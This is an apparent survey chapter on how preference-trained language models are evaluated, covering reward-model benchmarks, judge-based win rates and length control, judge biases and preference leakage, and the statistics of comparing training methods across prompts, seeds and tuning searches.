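Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found the same contrast between best-of-n and PPO. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. They ran PPO with 17 reward models. The benchmark identified the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they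 came from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. They therefore recommend copying the recipe of a top reward model rather than using the model itself.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran full RLHF training with different reward models and had people compare the resulting language models on a crowdsourcing platform. They used those votes to find which of 12 measures of a reward model best predicted people's preferences among the trained models.

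A reward model's benchmark accuracy is an equally uncertain guide to how well it works as an evaluator. The third reward model in the table ranks 76% of the data set's pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs written by the Pythia model, and a win rate depends on accuracy on model-written answers. The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward is similarly limited. Rafailov and colleagues found that it had almost no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC, and none for IPO among models of the same size. Wills and colleagues point out that this accuracy measures only whether training raised the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, which doesn't show that the model writes better answers.

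### Is win rate the right target?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure of a model that preference data alone can justify. They impose two requirements on a measure. First, when there is one prompt and each side has one possible answer, the measure must rise with the probability that the model's answer is preferred. Second, it must weight prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers by how often each occurs. The second requirement makes any such measure an average over single comparisons, and the first makes the averaged quantity h(P), where P is the probability of winning a comparison and h is any strictly increasing function.

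This rules out accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, since the model may rarely write the answers in those pairs. It is also a reason not to judge progress by DPO's loss, because a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath suggest choosing among saved models by win rate instead. If the same evaluator is then used for the published result, choosing this way is a mild form of optimisation against that evaluator.

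The theorem does not specify the function h, the opponent or the source of the preferences. When a reward model supplies the preferences, the win rate is a sound measure of how responses compare under that model, but it includes every error the model makes in predicting human preferences.

The harm an evaluator's errors do depends on whether they favour one method. Suppose people prefer a new method's answers to the old method's 45% of the time. An evaluator that gets a random 30% of comparisons wrong would report a win rate of 48%, which is too close to even but still favours the old method. Now suppose the evaluator is always right when the new method should win, but wrongly gives it 30% of the comparisons it should lose. This evaluator would report 61.5% and favour the new method, even though it agrees with people more often than the first evaluator does (83.5% of the time, against 70%).

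Training against an evaluator tends to produce this kind of one-sided error, because it favours answers that the evaluator overrates. These errors can't be detected from the evaluator's overall rate of agreement with people. A developer would have to check how often people agree with the evaluator separately for the comparisons each method won.

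## What does a judge-based win rate show?

A judge-based win rate measures how often a language model picks one model's answer over another's. The judge is usually a general-purpose chat model following written instructions. Judges and people mostly agree on which model is better when the two differ greatly in quality. They agree less when the models are similar in quality, as models trained from the same base with different losses often are. A judge's bias towards long or heavily formatted answers can then determine which model wins.

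### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The prompts resemble what people typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early chat model. For each prompt, the judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

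Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each one for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The benchmark compares each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own solution before rating the two answers on a five-point scale, then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one.

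MT-Bench usually scores a model's replies without comparing them with another model's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. GPT-4 marks each reply out of ten, and the score is the average of the 160 marks. The measure is coarse. Among 20 leading models, it gave clearly different scores to only 22.6% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

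### How length control works

A model can raise its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 just by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate was 22.9%.

Their remedy is a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It predicts that the evaluated model wins on prompt x with probability

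σ( θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ_x ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. In the last term, which accounts for prompts that are unusually hard for the opponent, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

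The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate γ_x for every prompt from the verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard, then keep these values fixed.
2. Fit θ, φ and ψ to the judge's verdicts on the model under evaluation. Each model has its own fit, so adding a new model leaves the older scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts. The result is the LC win rate.

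For example, suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1 and the prompt term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the opponent's has a predicted 57% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers the predicted chance to 38%.

Length control made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. With the same instructions to be brief or detailed, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also lowered the scores of some preference-trained models. Two Mistral models trained on PairRM's preferences, one with DPO and one with KTO, each fell eight places on the leaderboard.

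However, the adjustment does not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama-3-8B model trained to obey length limits. Its LC win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed, a range about as wide as SPPO's lead over iterative DPO in the SPPO paper.

The length adjustment can also fail when nearly all of a model's answers are far longer than the opponent's. In that case, tanh(d/s) is close to 1 on nearly every prompt, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. This may be why the adjustment behaved oddly in Tsai and colleagues' experiments with DNO. Very short answers can inflate the LC win rate too. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the LC win rate was 12.2% with a safeguard against such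 truncation and 25.9% without it.

### What the correlation with human votes covers

Papers often justify using AlpacaEval 2 by citing its 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues calculated this figure from the rankings of 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards. Without length control, the correlation was 0.94.

A high rank correlation across many models is weak evidence that a benchmark puts any two neighbouring models in the right order. Suppose a benchmark ranked 38 models but swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. It would order 19 neighbouring pairs wrongly and still have a correlation of 0.996 with the true ranking.

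The correlation also depends on which models are included. Across the 20 leading models that Li, Chiang and colleagues examined, it was 0.92 for the LC win rate and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. The paper's headline figure for Arena-Hard is 0.986.

The 0.98 correlation was measured with one combination of prompts, opponent and judge. Dubois and colleagues also tried other judges while keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. An older GPT-4 model scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The five models they compared stayed in the same order, but they did not check the new judges' rankings against human votes. The correlation therefore can't be assumed to hold when a paper changes the judge or the opponent, and the resulting scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, and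 they point out that this is not the default.

### Position, length and formatting

Early judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24%.

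*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that position bias is now negligible. None of the five judges from 2024 and 2025 scored above 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the first answer. But the two answers in this test were identical, and the 2023 judges also passed it by always declaring a tie, so it doesn't show that newer judges handle similar but different answers better. It is still sensible to judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts.

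To test whether judges favour longer answers, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded 23 answers, each with a reworded copy of a list it already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Soumik tested newer judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Another 50 pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. Each figure in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

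| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

People may also find formatted answers easier to read, so preferring markdown is not necessarily a mistake. But when two people judged 30 of the pairs, they chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. This is a small check, though the gap is large. Length control doesn't correct for formatting, so training a model in a way that makes it use more bullet points can raise its AlpacaEval 2 win rate without improving the content of its answers.

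### Judges related to the training data

A judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it was the judge than when humans were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but they had too little data to be sure of the cause. Models trained on a judge's output can benefit in the same way, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call *Preference Leakage*.

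GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral 7B was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting students against one another on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 prompts. For a pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average win rate the two judges give that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%.

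The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which corresponds to a win rate of about 62% from the related judge and 38% from the other. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges tend to choose similar responses. The pattern was the same with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student.

Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

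| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled preference pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to most DPO alternatives, where a model labels the pairs but doesn't write the answers. In DNO, a teacher also writes some of the chosen answers, so leakage could be larger. Leakage can easily mislead when only one method in a comparison has access to the judge's answers, but it matters less when all the methods learn from the same data, since each can then benefit.

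The judges could not reliably identify which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier picked out the correct student 82% of the time. Much of the effect appears to come from style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Warning the judge about the bias did not help, but calibrating its verdicts on a separate set of examples reduced a measure of one-sided errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

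### Does a higher win rate mean a better model?

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that judges prefer are also more knowledgeable, safer and better at following instructions. Their SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks and contains 152,380 items with known correct answers. They compared versions of Llama-3-8B after SFT on three data sets, and again after DPO.

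| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu SFT + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie SFT + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat SFT + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered the world-knowledge score every time. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model with DPO scored 28 points higher than the Tulu model with DPO on Arena-Hard, but lower on all three other measures.

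The size of the SFT data set and the variety of its prompts were the best predictors of SOS-Bench scores, and SFT generally contributed more than preference training did. ORPO and some other methods did better than DPO in this experiment, but none improved on the SFT model in every respect.

Feuer and colleagues had four of the judges rate style, correctness and other qualities separately, to find out which qualities the judges rewarded. The overall verdict correlated at 0.999 with the style rating and 0.88 with the correctness rating. This doesn't prove that style caused the verdict, because a judge's overall verdict on an answer may influence its ratings of the separate qualities.

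A second experiment changed the answers themselves. Altering one important fact in each lowered the Arena-Hard score by 13%, while rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison exaggerates how little the judge penalises factual errors, since the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected only one claim. Still, most developers would want a serious factual error to lower the score by more than 13%.

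The statement in the paper's abstract that judge preferences do not correlate with these concrete measures is too strong as a general claim. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated with the same tests at only 0.68 and 0.65. Part of the mismatch therefore comes from what people prefer, and a judge that imitated human voters perfectly would still show it.

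### A constant answer that wins

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a program that ignores the prompt and always returns the same irrelevant text can reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Length control raised the program's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 76.9% because its text was short.

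This result is evidence about deliberate cheating more than about ordinary training. The text was designed to confuse the judge, and simpler constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. Anyone who read a few of the model's answers would notice the trick. But the result does show that a high score alone isn't proof that a model answers questions at all.

Developers have since changed some of the benchmarks. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and can adjust for style as well as length. The style adjustment responds to the concern about style. The new judges may still be vulnerable to the constant answer, since replacing a judge does not test for that weakness. AlpacaEval 2 remains in use, and Tsai and colleagues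 (2026) took the constant-answer result into account when interpreting their scores.

### When the ranking depends on the opponent

A judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, as the group of voters did in the earlier example of cyclic preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on the AlpacaEval prompts. A judge compared every pair of models within each of four trios, in both orders.

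GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent in this way on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, with the highest rate for three models of similar quality. For GPT-3.5, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The order of the answers affected at least one of GPT-3.5's verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when order made no difference to its verdicts, so position bias is not the only cause.

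The cycles disappeared when the results were averaged over all the prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge and both orders of the answers counted, no three of the 20 models in the study beat one another in a circle. But the win rates did not fit a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

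Small discrepancies like this can change the order of closely matched models. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each in turn as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Sampling error probably accounts for some of these changes.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament in which every model plays every other, with ratings computed by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. The ratings still depend on which models take part, because a Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), but no single opponent determines the ranking.

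A full round-robin tournament among 20 models takes 190 pairings. Xu and colleagues also propose Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking (SWIM), which needs fewer pairings because it compares a new model mainly with others near its current rating. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about 5 pairings with SWIM instead of 19, and the correlation with human votes was nearly the same. A paper that compares five training methods needs only ten pairings for a full round robin.

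Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles in its preferences. Allowing it to declare ties made both problems worse.

### Why researchers use judges anyway

Judges are cheap and fast. Li, Chiang and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model at about $20 on Arena-Hard and $10 on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench. Collecting enough votes for a new model on Chatbot Arena can take weeks or months. Researchers could hardly compare several losses at several penalty weights using human raters alone.

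Model judges also often agree with people. *RainbowPO* notes that the original AlpacaEval was validated against 20,000 human annotations. On MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of comparisons, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When raters who disagreed with GPT-4 read its explanation, they found its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%, though the explanations could have persuaded them as well as corrected their mistakes.

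GPT-4 agreed with the raters more often when the gap between the models was larger, from about 70% of the time for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. When models are closely matched, errors that favour one method can reverse the result, as they can with reward models.

Better instructions can bring a judge's verdicts closer to human ones. Soumik had judges score five criteria, reason step by step and repeat each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, counting it as a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, ties included, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The cheaper Gemini judge cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, or less than a dollar for 805 prompts.

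Tests with checkable answers don't need a judge. Judges are least reliable when they can't work out the right answer themselves. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials on simple mathematics questions, but in only 3 of 20 when it first produced its own solution to use as a reference. Feuer and colleagues recommend using tests such as IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions, alongside general benchmarks like their own. Tests with checkable answers don't measure tone or helpfulness in open-ended conversation, so a judge or a person still has to assess those.

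Human evaluation seems uncommon in papers that propose DPO alternatives. Feuer and colleagues write that many papers report "solely or primarily" on judge benchmarks, and cite the SimPO and ORPO papers as examples. They give no count, so the share of papers that used human raters is unclear. The original DPO paper included a human comparison, but the main chat results for SimPO, SPPO, DNO, INPO, SELM and XPO come from language-model judges.

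## How large must a difference be to count?

Even an unbiased judge would give a method a slightly different win rate on another set of prompts. A gap between two methods can also come from randomness in training, from tuning one method more carefully than the other, or from testing so many methods that one scores well by chance. Any of these can produce a gap of a few points, and published leads are often no larger than that.

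### A finite set of prompts

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the prompts people might write. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move with another sample of the same size. For verdicts that are simply wins or losses, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n ),

where p is the win rate and n the number of prompts. At a win rate of 45% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, this comes to 1.75 points.

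If two independent evaluations each have a standard error of 1.75 points, the standard error of the difference between them is √(1.75² + 1.75²), or about 2.5 points. By the usual 95% test, a difference counts if equally good models would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. This requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.9 points. XPO's two-point lead over iterative DPO is well below that.

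A method whose true advantage is 4.9 points would pass the test about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 4.9 points as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true advantage has to be about 6.9 points.

The standard error is usually somewhat smaller on AlpacaEval 2 because its judge gives probabilities instead of only wins and losses. For one model with a raw win rate of 24.4%, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard error of 1.26 points, while the binomial formula gives 1.51.

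### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

The 4.9-point threshold is calculated as if the two models had answered different prompts. Usually they answer the same ones, and a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by taking the difference between the two models' results on each prompt.

Suppose model A beats the opponent on 362 of the 805 prompts and model B on 386, which gives win rates of 45% and 48%. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 400 prompts, with B alone winning 212 and A alone winning 188. The standard error of the gap would be about √400/805, or 2.5 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. If their results differ on only 100 prompts, split 62 to 38, the standard error falls to about √100/805, or 1.2 points, and the same 3-point gap is statistically significant at the 5% level.

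In general, with ρ for the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B ).

The table applies this to two models with win rates near 45% on 805 prompts. All figures except the correlation are in points.

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed to pass | True gap with an 80% chance of passing |
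|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of the difference between two models is usually about the same as one model's own error, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. The tests had right and wrong answers, so the rule may not carry over to judged win rates.

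Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaging. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, is not a safe substitute because it can increase the variation between questions, which triples in an example Miller gives.

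All these formulas assume the prompts are independent. MT-Bench's 160 marks come from only 80 conversations, and two marks from the same conversation are likely to be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

### The error printed beside an LC win rate

AlpacaEval calculates the standard error of a raw win rate from the spread of the judge's preferences across prompts. The error reported beside a length-controlled (LC) win rate is often far smaller, but it concerns only the regression used to adjust for length and doesn't show how much the score would change with other prompts. Tsai and colleagues, whose LC errors never exceeded 0.26 points, call it "an error of the regression fit, not a sampling error".

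Readers can be badly misled if they take the error printed with an LC win rate for a sampling error. In one comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Mistral 7B, IPO has an LC win rate of 24.52% with a printed error of 0.06, and SimPO has 23.05% with an error of 0.10. If these were sampling errors, the gap would be more than 12 standard errors. The same models' raw win rates have errors of about 1.3 points, and with errors of that size the gap would be less than one standard error in an unpaired test.

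A bootstrap can estimate the missing sampling error of the gap between two models. The researcher draws 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, refits the regression for both models on that draw, and records the difference in their LC win rates. The spread of these differences over a thousand or so draws estimates the error. Using the same draw for both models keeps the comparison paired.

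Adding more prompts does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also allow for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. A standard error of 1.75 points would then become 3.7 to 5.8. The effect on a comparison may be smaller, because a judge that is equally harsh on both methods leaves the gap between them unchanged.

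### One training run per method

The errors so far concern two particular trained models. A claim that one method is better than another also covers the models each method would produce if run again. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the data and the answers sampled for new pairs.

A comparison with one run per method can't show how much of a gap is due to these choices, and adding prompts doesn't help. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time, and by more than 5.5 points one time in twenty.

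The table shows the score of every run in two studies. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models and tested them on GSM8K. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning.

| Method | Model and test | Score of each run |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5B, GSM8K | 48.2, 49.4, 49.6 |
| IPO | 1.5B, GSM8K | 52.0, 52.2, 52.5 |
| KTO | 1.5B, GSM8K | 48.9, 51.3, 53.2 |
| DPO | 3B, GSM8K | 12.4, 16.5 |
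| KTO | 9B, CaveBench | 47.8, 50.3 |
| SimPO | 9B, CaveBench | 57.2, 57.2 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, IPO's average is 1.1 points higher than KTO's. But KTO scores higher in three of the nine possible pairings of one IPO run with one KTO run, so a researcher who ran each method only once could have ranked KTO above IPO.

Scores varied less between seeds in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.3 to 0.5 points for both DPO and a variant that beat it by about 4 points. The variation may be larger for judged win rates, since changing the seed in the XPO experiments could move chat scores by 3 to 4 points. It differs so much between methods and tasks that one paper's estimate can't be used for another.

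Tsai and colleagues trained Llama with the full DNO procedure twice, in different configurations. The LC win rates were close, at 45.3% and 43.9%, but the raw win rates differed by 6.5 points, at 48.3% and 41.8%. Some of that gap may come from the configurations rather than the seed.

Repeated runs help only if they differ. Li's first DPO runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored exactly 51.18% because the component that shuffles the training data did not use the seed. After Li fixed this, the three new runs scored 1.6 to 3.0 points lower. SimPO's two runs on CaveBench did differ, but their total scores matched by chance. They scored 57.0% and 55.0% on one group of 200 questions, and the differences cancelled out in the total.

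Pairing results by seed also helps. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports five seeds of SFT followed by DPO and calculates DPO's improvement within each seed. The average improvement on its main score was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. But testing seeds on one fixed set of prompts doesn't measure how the result would change with other prompts, so a comparison has to allow for variation across both seeds and prompts.

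### Unequal tuning

Developers usually try several settings of a method and report the best, so part of the reported score is luck. If 12 settings of a new method are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 12 will on average score 3.3 points higher than a single run of the baseline.

If the baseline has seven settings, its best score also benefits from luck, and the false gain shrinks to about half a point. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes such a search, with seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. Luck alone therefore gives little advantage to a method with moderately more settings. Developers can remove this advantage by choosing the setting on separate prompts and then retraining the model with new seeds.

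Tuning the baseline too little is more misleading, because tuning also brings real improvements that readers may credit to the new loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much tuning helps ORPO and ASFT, a similar method with a pointwise loss. Neither originally had a β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. They added one and searched over it, starting from the best learning rate at β = 1. The LC win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 3.46 points with ORPO and 8.27 with ASFT. On a summarisation task with a smaller model, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points.

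The tuned version of ASFT scored 8 points higher than the original, a difference that a paper could have reported as the advantage of a new method. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method the same search, over at least six values of β and four learning rates, many previously reported advantages disappeared. They also compared the average of each method's three best settings, to check that one lucky setting had not decided the result.

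The learning rate can matter as much as β. In the DNO experiments, changing it shifted win rates by 5 to 10 points. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) describes preference methods as extremely sensitive to the learning rate. That paper and Winata and colleagues both warn that earlier papers may have used poorly tuned baselines.

Giving every method the same settings is not fair either. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. Because SimPO averages over tokens, its β normally has to be much larger, and *Pre-DPO* searched values between 2.0 and 2.5. SimPO's low scores at small model sizes in Li's study may therefore be due more to this setting than to its loss.

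### Testing many methods

Suppose a researcher compares 19 new losses with DPO. None is better than DPO, but each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the new loss. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The usual two-sided test splits the 5% equally between wrongly favouring the new loss and wrongly favouring DPO, which lowers this chance to 38%. Both figures are calculated as if the comparisons were independent, although in practice they share the same DPO runs.

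The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, the significance threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.05/19, or about 0.26%. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so the overall error rate stays at or below 5% even if the comparisons are related. A gap must then reach about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. For two independent evaluations on 805 prompts, the required gap rises from 4.9 points to 7.5.

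In Li's test of 19 variants against DPO, two apparent improvements had p-values of 0.013 and 0.019, which pass at 5% but fail after the correction. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large between equally good methods.)

The correction makes real improvements harder to detect. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a true difference must be about 4 points to have an 80% chance of passing the ordinary test, and about 7 points to have the same chance of passing the corrected one. Li's estimate of 1 point does not match the variation between runs, which was typically about 2 points. Failing the corrected test is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

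The count of comparisons should include every benchmark, model size and saved checkpoint that could have supplied the headline result, and the variants the developers tried and dropped. Readers can't correct for attempts that a paper leaves out.

### What a paper should report

For readers to be able to use a comparison, the paper should give:

- the gap between the methods with its paired standard error, the number of prompts, and the judge's verdict on every prompt, so that others can repeat the calculation or compare a new model with the old ones;
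- for LC win rates, a bootstrap error in place of the regression error;
- the score of every training run, with at least three runs for each method whose rank matters;
- the settings searched for each method, including the baseline, and the data used to choose among them;
- every method and benchmark tried, with a correction if the claim rests on the best of them.

Most of this costs little. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired tests, grouped questions and multiple comparisons. Repeated training is the main expense, but it is modest for small models. Li estimates that about 240 runs, mostly on models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, cost roughly $705 in computing time. A DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model took about six hours on one H100 GPU. At that rate, three runs of each of five methods would take about 90 GPU-hours.

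## Which objective does best on a fixed set of preferences?

No objective wins all five comparisons described here. The most carefully tuned comparison found that pairwise losses beat pointwise losses on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and that the pairwise losses were hard to rank against each other. When another comparison has a different winner, its settings, scoring rule or training data can often explain why.

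### Eight losses, each with its own search

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). They used three base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They put each model through SFT on UltraChat, then trained it on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The search over β and the learning rate, described earlier, differed slightly between losses. On the Llama models, they tried DPO and IPO at three learning rates instead of four, and they tried SimPO at only one on the 8B model.

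The table gives the best result for each loss on the Llama models. Kimi K2.5 marked the MT-Bench answers.

| Loss | Type | 3B, LC win rate | 8B, LC win rate | 8B, Arena-Hard | 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.02% | 10.27% | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43% | 26.82% | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24% | 28.18% | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56% | 27.65% | 21.5 | 5.31 |
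| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67% | 28.25% | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36% | 23.15% | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33% | 23.21% | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62% | 23.19% | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63% | 20.82% | 13.5 | 4.96 |

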